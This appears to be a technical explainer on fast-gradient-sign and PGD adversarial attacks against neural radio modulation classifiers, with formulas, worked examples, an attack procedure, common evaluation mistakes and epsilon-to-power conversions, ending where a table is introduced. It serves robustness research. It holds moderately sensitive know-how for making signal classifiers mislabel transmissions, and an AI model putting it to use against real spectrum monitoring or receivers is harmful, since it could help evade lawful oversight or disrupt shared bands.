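# Gradient-sign adversarial examples against radio modulation classifiers: wrong labels, high confidence and the effect of perturbation size

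## What a modulation classifier receives and what it reports

Automatic modulation classification (AMC) means identifying, from a received radio signal alone, which modulation the transmitter used. A modulation is a rule for putting information onto a radio wave, and a receiver needs the rule to recover the information. Earlier systems used likelihood tests or hand-designed statistics. Since 2016, neural networks that work on raw samples have replaced these methods in much of the field. As with image classifiers, a small, carefully computed change to the input can switch the network's label, and the network may assign 80 or 90% confidence to the wrong one.

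Modulation classifiers have civilian and military uses. O'Shea and West (2016), in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*, mention enforcement of spectrum rules by regulators and dynamic spectrum access, in which radios use frequencies that other users leave idle. According to Huang, Zhang and colleagues' survey *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (2026), network operators can trace interference by its modulation, which is especially important in ground-to-air links for civil aviation. Yu, Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning*, also mention electronic warfare and threat analysis.

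The harm from a wrong label depends on who is receiving the signal. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, consider an eavesdropper who detects a signal, isolates it, classifies its modulation and then perhaps demodulates it. A wrong label spoils the demodulation. This is a security failure for the eavesdropper but privacy for the transmitter, and Flowers and colleagues decline to take a side. In a shared band, a transmitter that passes for a licensed user can keep others off a channel.

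### From bits to I/Q samples

A carrier wave is a sinusoid, A cos(2πft + φ), and a transmitter can vary its amplitude A, its phase φ or its frequency f. Digital modulations vary them in steps called symbols. In BPSK (binary phase-shift keying), the phase takes one of two values half a turn apart, so each symbol carries one bit. QPSK uses four phases and carries two bits per symbol. Quadrature amplitude modulation (QAM) varies both amplitude and phase. 16-QAM has 16 combinations and carries four bits per symbol, and 64-QAM has 64 and carries six. Frequency-shift keying switches the frequency instead, and Bluetooth uses a smoothed version of it. Analog modulations such as AM and FM vary the wave continuously, typically to carry a voice signal.

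A wave with amplitude A, phase φ and carrier frequency f can be written as I cos(2πft) − Q sin(2πft), where I = A cos φ is the in-phase component and Q = A sin φ is the quadrature component. As Ijaz and Aafaq describe in *HFEMCNet* (2026), a receiver obtains these components by multiplying the incoming wave by a cosine and by a sine at the carrier frequency, filtering out the fast-varying products, and digitising what remains at regular intervals. Each sample is a complex number, I + jQ. Its amplitude is √(I² + Q²), and its phase is the angle of the point (I, Q).

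A modulation's constellation is a plot of its symbols, with I on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical. Phase-shift keying spaces the points evenly around a circle, and QAM puts them on a square grid. In *Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification*, Boegner, Gulati and colleagues (2022) scale that grid to run from −1 to +1 on both axes. Neighbouring points are then 0.67 apart in 16-QAM and 0.29 apart in 64-QAM, so 64-QAM tolerates less disturbance, though it carries more bits per symbol.

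In a real receiver, several effects besides noise distort the signal that reaches the classifier. Transmitters smooth the jumps between symbols to save bandwidth, which blends each symbol into its neighbours. The transmitter's and receiver's oscillators never match exactly, so the constellation arrives rotated and keeps turning. Reflections add delayed copies of the signal.

### Signal, noise and decibels

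The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Engineers express it in decibels, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. If the signal's average power (the mean of I² + Q² over the samples) is 1 and the noise power is 0.1, the ratio is 10 and the SNR is 10 dB. Amplitude scales with the square root of power, so the noise amplitude is still about 0.32 times the signal amplitude. At 18 dB the signal has about 63 times the noise's power, at 0 dB the two powers are equal, and at −20 dB the noise has 100 times the signal's power.

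The definition of SNR varies between datasets. Some fix the energy per symbol relative to the noise, and others fix the energy per bit. A 64-QAM symbol carries six bits and a BPSK symbol carries one, so at equal energy per bit the 64-QAM symbol has six times the energy, or 7.8 dB more. Boegner and colleagues argue for the per-symbol definition, because a network can otherwise learn to tell modulations apart by their power.

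### The benchmark dataset

Most of the attack literature uses one public dataset, RML2016.10a. It holds 220,000 short recordings, or windows, with 1,000 for each of 11 modulations at each of 20 SNR levels, from −20 to 18 dB in steps of 2. Eight of the modulations are digital (BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK, 16-QAM, 64-QAM, PAM4, GFSK and CPFSK) and three are analog (wideband FM, or WBFM, and two forms of AM, AM-DSB and AM-SSB).

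O'Shea and West synthesized every signal in the dataset with GNU Radio, an open-source signal-processing toolkit. The digital signals carry the works of Shakespeare, scrambled so that all bit patterns are equally common. The analog signals carry an episode of the podcast *Serial*, including its pauses. A simulated channel then adds clock drift, carrier-frequency drift, fading, reflections and noise. Each window of 128 complex samples is scaled to a fixed energy and stored as a 2 × 128 array, with I in one row and Q in the other.

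According to Boegner and colleagues, the 2016 simulation applied the same random impairments to every modulation, so a network may learn to undo that channel instead of learning what distinguishes the signals. The dataset also has no official split into training and test data, so researchers have each made their own.

### From a window to a label

Most early attack papers target VT-CNN2, a convolutional neural network (CNN) with two convolutional and two dense layers. It goes back to *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks* (O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy, 2016). The network is tiny by current standards, and a single window is easy to follow through it.

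The first layer slides 256 filters along the window. Each filter covers three consecutive samples and passes over the I row and the Q row separately, so it can respond to a slope or a jump in one row but can't compare the two. The second layer has 80 filters that span both rows. This is where the network first combines I with Q, which it must do to detect phase. After each of these layers, a function called ReLU sets negative values to zero. The result is roughly 10,000 numbers. A dense layer, in which every output depends on every input, reduces them to 256, and the last layer reduces those to 11, one for each modulation.

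These 11 numbers are the logits, z₁ to z₁₁. They are raw scores with no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₁))

The label is the class with the largest p, and that p is the softmax confidence. For example, if the network gives a window of 16-QAM a logit of 5 for 16-QAM, 4 for 64-QAM and 0 for each of the other nine classes, softmax turns these into 70% for 16-QAM, about 26% for 64-QAM and about 0.5% for each of the rest. The logit margin, which is the true class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes, is 1. Adding the same constant to all 11 logits would not change the probabilities or the margin, because both depend only on the differences between logits.

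Training for this task usually measures error with the cross-entropy loss, as West and O'Shea note in *Deep Architectures for Modulation Recognition* (2017). With a single correct class, the loss is L = −ln p(true class). In the example, that is −ln 0.70, or 0.36. A network that spread its probability evenly over the 11 classes would have a loss of 2.40, and one that gave the right class only 1% would have a loss of 4.6.

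During training, an algorithm computes how the loss changes with each of the network's weights and nudges the weights to bring it down. The same calculation, backpropagation, can be carried one step further, to the input. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL: 256 numbers, one for each I and Q value in the window. Each gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up slightly while all the weights stayed put. By the chain rule,

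∇ₓL = Σⱼ (pⱼ − tⱼ) ∇ₓzⱼ

where tⱼ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. In the example the coefficients are −0.30 for 16-QAM, +0.26 for 64-QAM and under 0.005 for each other class. Moving the input along this gradient therefore mostly means pushing 16-QAM's logit down and 64-QAM's up. Flowers and colleagues describe the attack as training turned around: training fixes the data and adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while the attacker fixes the weights and adjusts the data to raise it.

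### How accurate the classifiers are without an attacker

After only three passes over the training data, a small CNN of this kind reaches about 60% accuracy over all SNRs and 82–84% from 6 dB upward. The overall figure is lower because it includes windows too noisy for any network to classify. At −20 dB every network performs at chance, which is 9% with 11 classes.

Ijaz and Aafaq give accuracy at every SNR level for 14 networks on RML2016.10a. The table shows three of them: O'Shea and colleagues' CNN; MCLDNN, a 2020 design that adds recurrent layers to track changes over time; and Ijaz and Aafaq's own HFEMCNet, which also uses the signal's frequency spectrum as input.

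| SNR | O'Shea and colleagues' CNN (2016) | MCLDNN (2020) | HFEMCNet (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 dB | 9.0% | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| −10 dB | 25.3% | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| −6 dB | 54.4% | 54.5% | 55.0% |
| 0 dB | 78.1% | 88.4% | 90.2% |
| 10 dB | 82.2% | 91.6% | 93.0% |
| 18 dB | 81.6% | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Average of all 20 levels | 56.0% | 61.8% | 62.6% |

A decade of work has barely improved accuracy on this dataset at SNRs of −6 dB and below. The gains are at higher SNRs, and from 2 dB upward the two newer networks make less than half as many errors as the 2016 CNN.

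Other recent results are similar. The transformer in *Mixture-of-Experts Transformer for Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) averages 63.7% and peaks at 93.5%. Huang and colleagues trained eight standard networks with ten random seeds each, and the best reached 91.6%, at 12 dB. *SpectrumFM* (2025), a large model for several radio tasks, reaches 66.2%, but that is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, so it isn't directly comparable. Differences of about a percentage point shouldn't count for much, because the same design, MCLDNN, averages 61.8% in Ijaz and Aafaq's tests and 61.0% in those of the mixture-of-experts paper.

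In 2016, O'Shea and colleagues reported 87.4% accuracy over all SNRs, far higher than any figure above. They measured it on an earlier dataset, so it is of little use for judging accuracy on RML2016.10a.

Most of the errors that remain at high SNR are confusions within two pairs of modulations, one digital and one analog. The digital pair is 16-QAM and 64-QAM, whose constellations are both square grids, so noise and rotation can blur the points of one into those of the other. The short window probably makes this worse. At roughly eight samples per symbol, it holds about 16 symbols, so a 64-QAM signal can visit at most a quarter of its constellation points. West and O'Shea thought better synchronisation would help with this pair, but were less hopeful about the analog one.

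That second pair is AM-DSB and WBFM, which classifiers confuse because of how the dataset was made. When the speaker on the podcast pauses, there is no voice to modulate, and both signals become a bare carrier, so no classifier can tell them apart. Even at 12 dB, the mixture-of-experts network labels fewer than half of the WBFM windows correctly. WBFM is one of 11 classes, so these errors alone lower accuracy by at least 4.5 points, which explains much of why results have clustered around 93%. When an attack paper reports a WBFM window labelled AM-DSB, the classifier may have made the same error without the attack.

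### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately to make a classifier get it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in image classifiers in 2013. A year later, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published the fast gradient sign method, which produces adversarial examples in one step and takes little compute. In August 2018, Sadeghi and Larsson applied adversarial attacks to radio in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*. They found that very weak perturbations could sharply reduce VT-CNN2's accuracy on RML2016.10a.

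Sadeghi and Larsson define the problem as finding the smallest perturbation r that changes the label when added to a window x. They measure the size of r by the square root of the sum of its squared values, which for a radio signal corresponds directly to power. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, such as labelling QPSK as AM-DSB. Flowers and colleagues also list a weaker goal, which is to lower the confidence while the label stays correct.

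The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's structure and all its weights, and can compute ∇ₓL exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights, but papers differ on what else the term implies. Sadeghi and Larsson use it for an attacker with no knowledge of the classifier or only limited knowledge, while Flowers and colleagues use it for one who lacks the network but has the entire training dataset. An attacker might also know only the labels that the classifier returns for a limited number of test signals. A paper's claim of "black-box" success therefore needs checking against what its attacker was given.

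An attacker with direct access adds the perturbation to the 256 numbers just before they enter the network, so nothing disturbs it on the way. Flowers and colleagues consider this useful for finding a classifier's worst case but less realistic as a threat, since anyone able to do it has already broken into the receiver's signal processing. A perturbation sent over the air must still work after the channel, noise and the receiver's filters have altered it. If the sender also wants a friendly receiver to get a message, the perturbation must leave that message readable.

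## Computing a gradient-sign perturbation for an I/Q waveform

An attacker uses the gradient ∇ₓL by turning its 256 rates of change into a perturbation of limited size. The best way to do this depends on how the attacker measures size.

Write g for the gradient and η for the perturbation, each with n entries. If η is small, the loss after the perturbation is roughly

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

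This first-order expansion treats the loss as a straight slope around x and leaves out its curvature. Suppose that no single I or Q value may change by more than ε. Each product contains only one entry of η, so the attacker can maximise the products one at a time, with ηᵢ = +ε where gᵢ is positive and ηᵢ = −ε where it is negative. Every product then equals ε|gᵢ|. The whole perturbation is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

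and the predicted rise in loss is ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), which is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced this formula for image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They write J for the loss, as do many radio papers. The products of the elements of η and the gradient all add up, whereas they would largely cancel if the signs of η were random. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues identify this as the difference between adversarial and random noise in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018).

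### A four-number example

A window of two complex samples might have the gradient (0.4, −0.1, 0.3, −0.2). With ε = 0.05, the signs of these entries give η = (0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05). The absolute values of the entries sum to 1.0, so the predicted rise in loss is 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.05.

The energy of this perturbation, the sum of its squared entries, is 4 × 0.0025 = 0.01. An attacker could spend the same energy on a step along the gradient itself, with each entry in proportion to g. The gradient's L2 norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is √0.30, or 0.548, and the step's is √0.01, or 0.1. Scaling g by 0.1/0.548 gives the right-hand column:

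| | Sign step | Step along the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Change to value 1 | +0.050 | +0.073 |
| Change to value 2 | −0.050 | −0.018 |
| Change to value 3 | +0.050 | +0.055 |
| Change to value 4 | −0.050 | −0.037 |
| Largest change | 0.050 | 0.073 |
| Energy | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Predicted rise in loss | 0.050 | 0.055 |

The step along the gradient raises the loss by about 10% more than the sign step for the same energy, but two of its entries exceed the limit of 0.05. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, in general, the sign step achieves the largest first-order rise in loss under a per-value limit of ε, and that this rise equals ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. If the L2 norm is limited instead, only a step along the gradient achieves the largest first-order rise, which is the limit times the gradient's L2 norm.

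The sign step is the best first-order step under a per-value limit but generally falls short under a power limit. The shortfall depends on how much the gradient entries vary in magnitude. In the example, a step along the gradient could reach a rise of 0.050 with 17% (0.8 dB) less energy. If all the entries had the same magnitude, the two steps would coincide. If the entries followed a bell curve around zero, the sign step would need about 2 dB more power for the same predicted rise, and it would need even more if a few entries dominated.

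The per-value limit comes from work on images. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a good classifier should ignore changes that small in every pixel. For radio, Sadeghi and Larsson call the L2 norm the natural choice because it accounts for the perturbation's power. As Flowers and colleagues note, a transmitter also has a fixed power budget, so putting power into the perturbation leaves less for the signal.

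A per-value limit also depends on an arbitrary choice of phase. If the receiver's oscillator is off by an eighth of a turn, a change of (ε, ε) to one complex sample becomes (1.41ε, 0), which has the same power but exceeds the limit of ε.

The sign step is still useful in radio because it takes only one gradient computation and ε directly determines its power. But a classifier that withstands the sign step at a given power may still fail against a better-shaped perturbation of the same power.

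### The procedure

With direct access to a classifier's input and weights, the computation runs as follows.

1. Normalise the window exactly as in training. Flowers and colleagues, for example, scale each window to an average power of 1.
2. Run the forward pass with the network in evaluation mode, and record the logits and the label.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss for the true label.
4. Run the backward pass all the way to the input, which gives ∇ₓL as a 2 × 128 array.
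5. Take the sign of every entry, treating I and Q as separate real numbers.
6. Multiply the signs by ε.
7. Add the result to the window.
8. Classify the perturbed window with the same network, and compare its label and logits with those from step 2.

The method requires two forward passes and one backward pass per window. An official tutorial for the neural-network library PyTorch implements it for images of handwritten digits. For modulation classifiers, the open-source library rfml provides it as a single function, which takes the window, the true label and a signal-to-perturbation ratio, and calculates ε from that ratio (the next section explains the conversion to decibels).

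Some papers write step 5 as two formulas. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, add ε·sign(∇_I J) to the I channel and ε·sign(∇_Q J) to the Q channel, with 1,024 values in each. This is the same perturbation, because the sign function works on one number at a time and a single backward pass supplies both gradients. Code that stores samples as complex numbers needs to take the sign of the real and imaginary parts separately. The usual sign of a complex number z is z/|z|, which has magnitude 1 and would give a perturbation with a different shape and half the power.

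### The shape of the perturbation

Since I and Q each change by +ε or −ε, the perturbation of a complex sample can take only four values: (ε, ε), (ε, −ε), (−ε, ε) and (−ε, −ε). All four have magnitude √2·ε, and they form a square, like a QPSK constellation. Plotted against time, each channel of the perturbation jumps irregularly between +ε and −ε.

Flowers and colleagues show this box shape on a BPSK window with a PSR of −10 dB. The boxes are easy to see in the Q channel, which contains little besides the perturbation, and harder to see in the I channel, where the BPSK signal lies. The clean and perturbed waveforms differ most visibly around the symbol positions, and Flowers and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned something about symbol timing.

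Taking the sign also discards the gradient's magnitudes, so a sample with almost no influence on the loss receives as much power as the most influential one. The abrupt jumps in the perturbation spread some of its power outside the signal's band, where a receiver's filters can remove it if the perturbation is sent over the air.

### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the method's success with a linear model. Suppose a classifier computes a score as a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Adding ε·sign(w) to the input raises the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). If m is the average absolute weight, the rise is εmn, which grows in proportion to the input length n even though no input value changes by more than ε.

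With ε = 0.01, m = 0.05 and 256 input values, for example, the score rises by 0.128. With 1,024 values and the same average weight, it rises by 0.512, four times as much. The perturbation's L2 norm only doubles, from 0.16 to 0.32, because the norm of n entries of size ε is √(nε²) = ε√n.

For a given ε, the L2 norm of a gradient-sign perturbation grows with the square root of the number of values, n, not linearly as *Deep Neural Networks based Modrec* (Ahmed, Chakravarty and Newhouse, 2018) states in an early test on RML2016.10a-type signals. At ε = 0.05, which the paper uses, the norm is 0.8 for n = 256 and would be 1.6 for n = 1,024, whereas linear growth would give 3.2. The energy, nε², does grow linearly, as does the effect on a linear score with fixed average weight. The error doesn't affect the paper's measurements, since all its windows have the same length, but it would mislead anyone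 who used it to compare perturbations across window lengths. At constant average power, the signal's own L2 norm also grows with √n, so for a given ε the PSR doesn't depend on window length.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct the linear argument. Networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights, because the standard initialisation makes a typical weight proportional to 1/√n. The average weight m therefore shrinks as n grows, so the effect εmn grows only as √n. They prove this √n growth for many common architectures at initialisation. In their experiments on image classifiers, the dependence on input size persisted after training, though stronger regularisation (penalties that keep the gradients small) weakened it.

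Flowers and colleagues ran a related test on radio signals, training three versions of a network on windows of 128, 256 and 512 complex samples from a synthetic dataset with five modulations. Without an attack, the longest window gave the best accuracy. Once the perturbation's power rose above −15 dB relative to the signal, the order reversed and the shortest window did best. This fits the prediction, but input length wasn't the only difference between the networks, because a longer window also enlarges the first dense layer.

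For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the sign step is exactly the most damaging perturbation that the per-value limit allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the perturbation raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They argue that deep networks are also close enough to linear for the step to work, because designers choose components such as ReLU that are nearly linear and therefore easy to train.

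*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. A ReLU network is exactly linear only within a region of input space where the same units stay active. The paper traced the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crossed many such regions, and that gradient-sign directions tended to cross more of them than random directions did. That rules out strict linearity between the two images, but it doesn't show that the slope changes much from one region to the next. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order predictions matched the measured damage closely. Both results would be consistent with a network output whose slope changes many times along the line, but only slightly each time.

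A rough calculation can test the linear approximation for modulation classifiers. In a linear model with 256 weights of equal size, the sign perturbation shifts the score 16 times as far as random noise of the same power typically does, so the noise would need 24 dB more power to have the same effect. Flowers and colleagues compared the loss of accuracy instead and measured a gap of only 8 dB at a PSR of −10 dB. Accuracy isn't a linear score, and noise can reduce it in other ways, but the linear approximation is probably a poor guide to perturbations that large.

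### Targeted, power-limited and iterative versions

A targeted attack lowers the loss for a label of the attacker's choice instead of raising it for the true one. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), a study of networks that recognise individual transmitters, gives both formulas. The targeted one is

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y_target))

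with a minus sign where the untargeted formula has a plus. Forgetting to flip the sign drives the window away from the target.

If the target is the runner-up class, targeted and untargeted attacks produce nearly the same perturbation. For the earlier 16-QAM window, the untargeted step weights the logit gradients of 16-QAM and 64-QAM by −0.30 and +0.26, while a step targeted at 64-QAM weights them by −0.70 and +0.74. The proportions are almost the same, and the sign function discards the overall scale. A more distant target, such as an analog modulation, gives a different direction. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) also describes versions that target a random class or the class with the lowest predicted probability.

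For a power limit, the attacker drops the sign and rescales the gradient to a chosen L2 norm p:

η = p · ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂

Sadeghi and Larsson build their attack from steps of this kind. For each possible class, they compute the normalised gradient towards it and search by bisection for the shortest step that changes the label. They then keep the step that uses the least power. This tailors the perturbation to each window, whereas the plain sign method applies the same ε to all of them.

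In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019), Usama, Asim and colleagues object that most attacks on modulation classifiers had used the gradient-sign method, which its inventors designed for speed rather than to minimise the perturbation. They instead use the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses repeated optimisation to search for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that causes a wrong label.

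The attack names are confusing. In Foolbox, a widely used attack library, FGSM means the sign step, FGM (fast gradient method) means the L2 step, and PGD means the iterated sign step unless the user asks for the L2 version. Papers use the names less consistently. For example, Usama and colleagues describe Sadeghi and Larsson's attack as a variant of FGSM, although it never takes the sign of the gradient. Comparing published results therefore requires checking the formula as well as the name.

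Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the sign step with a smaller step size α and computes a new gradient each time:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾)) )

The projection Π brings the result back within the limit. For a per-value limit, it clips each I and Q value to within ε of its original. For an L2 limit, it shrinks the whole perturbation when its norm exceeds the limit.

Recomputing the gradient at each step lets PGD follow a curved loss. In the four-number example, the second gradient entry is −0.1, so the one-step method lowers that value by the full 0.05. If the entry became positive after the other values had moved a little, PGD would reverse direction on that value, while the one-step method would keep the wrong sign. Some PGD entries may therefore end up inside the limit instead of at ±ε, so at equal ε a PGD perturbation never has more power than a one-step perturbation.

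*Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists PGD alongside the basic iterative method (BIM). One formula uses projection and the other uses clipping, which are the same operation when the limit applies to each value separately. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, the two attacks are nearly identical apart from PGD's random starting point, so running both adds little.

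*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses typical PGD settings on a 24-class modulation classifier: a limit of 0.16, steps of a quarter of that limit and 10 iterations. Four steps in the same direction take a value from its starting point to the limit, and the other six allow corrections.

Studies of other radio networks also distinguish single-step from multi-step attacks. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) tests neural receivers against L2-limited PGD, a single L2 step and Gaussian noise, all at the same perturbation power, which is a fairer comparison for radio than using the same ε.

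### Mistakes that spoil the result

Most of the common mistakes in computing the perturbation produce no error message. The waveform still changes slightly, and the classifier looks more robust than it is.

One mistake is to compute the gradient with the network still in training mode. Many modulation classifiers use dropout, which switches off a random share of the units on each training pass, so the gradient is computed for a randomly reduced version of the network being tested. Training mode also affects batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network. In evaluation mode it uses averages stored during training, but in training mode it uses those of the current batch, so each window's result depends on the other windows in the batch. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, found that the extra vulnerability caused by batch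 normalisation disappeared when they replaced the stored averages with those of the batch. Accidentally testing in training mode could therefore make a vulnerable classifier look robust. According to a changelog on PyUp, the Foolbox library has warned about training mode every time since version 2.3.0, instead of only once.

The procedure above adds the perturbation directly to the normalised window, so the gradient needs no extra step. If the perturbation is added to the raw samples and the receiver normalises afterwards, the gradient has to pass through the normalisation too. PyTorch's image tutorial uses a shortcut: it computes the gradient on normalised pixels, converts the image back to its original scale, adds the perturbation and normalises again. This works because the scale factor is a fixed positive number, so it can't change the gradient's signs.

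Scaling each window by its own power is different, because the factor depends on the samples. Making the whole raw window 10% larger leaves the normalised window unchanged, so the loss can't respond to that change. Up to a positive factor, the correct gradient for the raw samples is

g − x · (x·g) / ‖x‖²

where x is the normalised window, g is the gradient computed on it, and x·g is the sum of the products of their entries. The subtraction removes the part of g that lies along the signal, and it can flip the sign of some entries.

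Input scaling affects accuracy even without an attack. Ahmed and colleagues report that a "scaling oracle" raised their clean accuracy from about 78% to 94%, while improper scaling lowered it. When an adversarial example fails to fool a model, Foolbox's *FAQ* suggests first checking for a similar scaling mismatch between the attacked model and the evaluated one. Software written for images can also cause problems. Torchattacks requires inputs between 0 and 1, but I/Q samples are negative about half the time, so clipping them to that range would destroy the waveform.

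The choice of label in step 3 matters only for windows that the network misclassifies. Raising the loss for the wrong predicted label pushes such a window away from that label and may restore the correct one, so adversarial accuracy comes out too high. Small networks mislabel roughly 40% of windows across all of RML2016.10a. PyTorch's tutorial avoids the issue by skipping inputs that the network already misclassifies.

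Ahmed and colleagues plot one window that the classifier labeled incorrectly before the perturbation and correctly after it. This could readily happen if they computed the gradient using the predicted label. It could also happen with the true label if the loss is curved enough within ε. They don't specify which label they used.

Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the predicted label when the classifier has been trained on gradient-sign examples. They trained an image classifier this way and found that it labelled such examples more accurately than clean images. They call this label leaking, and believe the network had learned to infer the true label from the one-step perturbation, which depends on that label in a simple, predictable way. The effect vanished when they used the predicted label or an iterative attack. For a modulation classifier trained on gradient-sign examples, PGD with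 the true label avoids both problems.

The computation can also fail when the classifier is very confident in the true class. As that class's probability approaches 1, the coefficients pⱼ − tⱼ in the gradient approach zero, and rounding may make the signs wrong or the gradient exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so those values don't change. Captum, a PyTorch library for interpreting models, also leaves values unchanged wherever the gradient's magnitude is below a small threshold.

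A few quick tests catch most of these errors. With a very small ε, the loss should rise by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and a large mismatch points to a wrong gradient. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends checking that iterative attacks beat one-step attacks, that a larger perturbation limit makes an attack more successful, that accuracy falls to chance under very large perturbations, and that random noise of the same size reduces accuracy less. Results can also be compared with the rfml example, where a small CNN drops from 83.1% accuracy to 9.2% at an SNR of 18 dB and a PSR of −10 dB. According to its documentation, the script probably tests on some of the training data, so these numbers are suitable for checking code but not for judging a classifier.

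## Setting epsilon and converting it to signal power

Epsilon has the same units as the classifier's input. An 8-bit image has a fixed scale, from 0 for black to 255 for white, but I/Q samples have no standard unit. If a radio receiver doubles its amplifier gain, every sample doubles while the modulation and the SNR stay the same. A perturbation of ±0.05 is a 5% change to samples of typical size 1, but it is five times as large as samples of typical size 0.01. Readers therefore can't judge the strength of an attack from ε = 0.05 unless they also know the scale of the samples.

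Power ratios avoid the problem because a change of gain scales the signal, the noise and the perturbation by the same factor. Sadeghi and Larsson introduced two for modulation classifiers. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is the perturbation's power divided by the signal's, and the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is the perturbation's power divided by the noise's.

### From ε to decibels

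Every complex sample of a gradient-sign perturbation has magnitude √2·ε, so its power is 2ε² throughout the window. Let P be the signal's mean power per complex sample, the average of I² + Q². Then

PSR = 2ε² / P

or 10·log₁₀(2ε²/P) in decibels. To go the other way, from a chosen PSR in decibels to the ε that produces it,

ε = √(P · 10^(PSR/10) / 2)

Doubling ε raises the perturbation power by 6 dB, and multiplying it by ten raises it by 20 dB. Averaging the signal and perturbation powers over the 256 separate numbers in a window, instead of its 128 complex samples, halves both and leaves their ratio unchanged. Averaging only one of them this way shifts the ratio by a factor of 2, or 3 dB, which is an easy mistake to make.

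The PNR follows from the PSR and the SNR:

PNR [dB] = PSR [dB] + SNR [dB]

At a PSR of −20 dB and an SNR of 10 dB, the PNR is −10 dB, so the perturbation has a tenth of the noise's power. At an SNR of 18 dB, the same perturbation has a PNR of −2 dB, or about 63% of the noise's power.

A recorded window contains signal and noise, so a P computed from its samples includes the power of both. If s is the SNR as a plain ratio, the signal accounts for s/(1 + s) of the window's power. The PSR relative to the signal alone is therefore higher than 2ε²/P by a factor of (1 + s)/s, which is 0.4 dB at an SNR of 10 dB, 3 dB at 0 dB and 10.4 dB at −10 dB. For noisy windows, a paper needs to state which power the ratio uses.

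### The formula with samples per symbol

Flowers and colleagues fix the energy of each symbol at 1 instead of the power of each sample. With sps samples per symbol, the mean power is P = 1/sps. Writing R for the signal-to-perturbation ratio in decibels, which is the PSR with its sign reversed, they get

ε = √(10^(−R/10) / (2·sps))

This is the general formula with 1/sps in place of P. The paper's signals have 8 samples per symbol (sps), so R = 10 dB gives ε = 0.079 and R = 55 dB gives ε = 0.00044. The exponent in the printed formula is easy to misread because it contains Eⱼ, which elsewhere in the paper stands for the perturbation's own energy. That energy is −10 dB when R = 10 dB, and putting −10 into the printed formula gives ε = 0.79, which is ten times too large.

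The network rescales every input to an average power of 1, which multiplies these samples by 2.83, so a perturbation of 0.079 reaches the first layer as roughly 0.224. The rescaling leaves the PSR at −10 dB. Flowers and colleagues compare their 0.079 with the 0.007 that fooled an image classifier in a well-known example using a photograph of a panda, but caution that the tasks and input sizes differ too much for an exact comparison. The choice of scale also complicates the comparison, because Flowers and colleagues would have reported 0.224 for the same attack if their signals had unit power.

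Sources also disagree on the number of samples per symbol in RML2016.10a. *Distributed Deep Learning Models for Wireless Signal Classification with Low-Cost Spectrum Sensors* (2017) gives 4. Flowers and colleagues give 8, and so does *Characterization of intended and unintended RF emissions* (Sathyanarayanan, 2024), a doctoral thesis that rebuilds the dataset. If the true value is 8, using 4 gives an ε of 0.112 instead of 0.079 and makes the attack 3 dB stronger than intended. Measuring P directly from the samples removes the need for this number.

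Flowers and colleagues obtain the perturbation-to-noise ratio per symbol, Eⱼ/N₀, by subtracting R from Eₛ/N₀, the symbol energy relative to the noise. If N₀ has its textbook meaning, the noise power per unit of bandwidth, then at 8 samples per symbol this ratio is 9 dB higher than the PNR computed sample by sample.

### One epsilon on four scales

The table shows the conversion for four ways of scaling a window of 128 complex samples. The last row is for windows divided by the sum of their samples' magnitudes, and its figures assume a signal of constant magnitude, such as noiseless frequency-shift keying.

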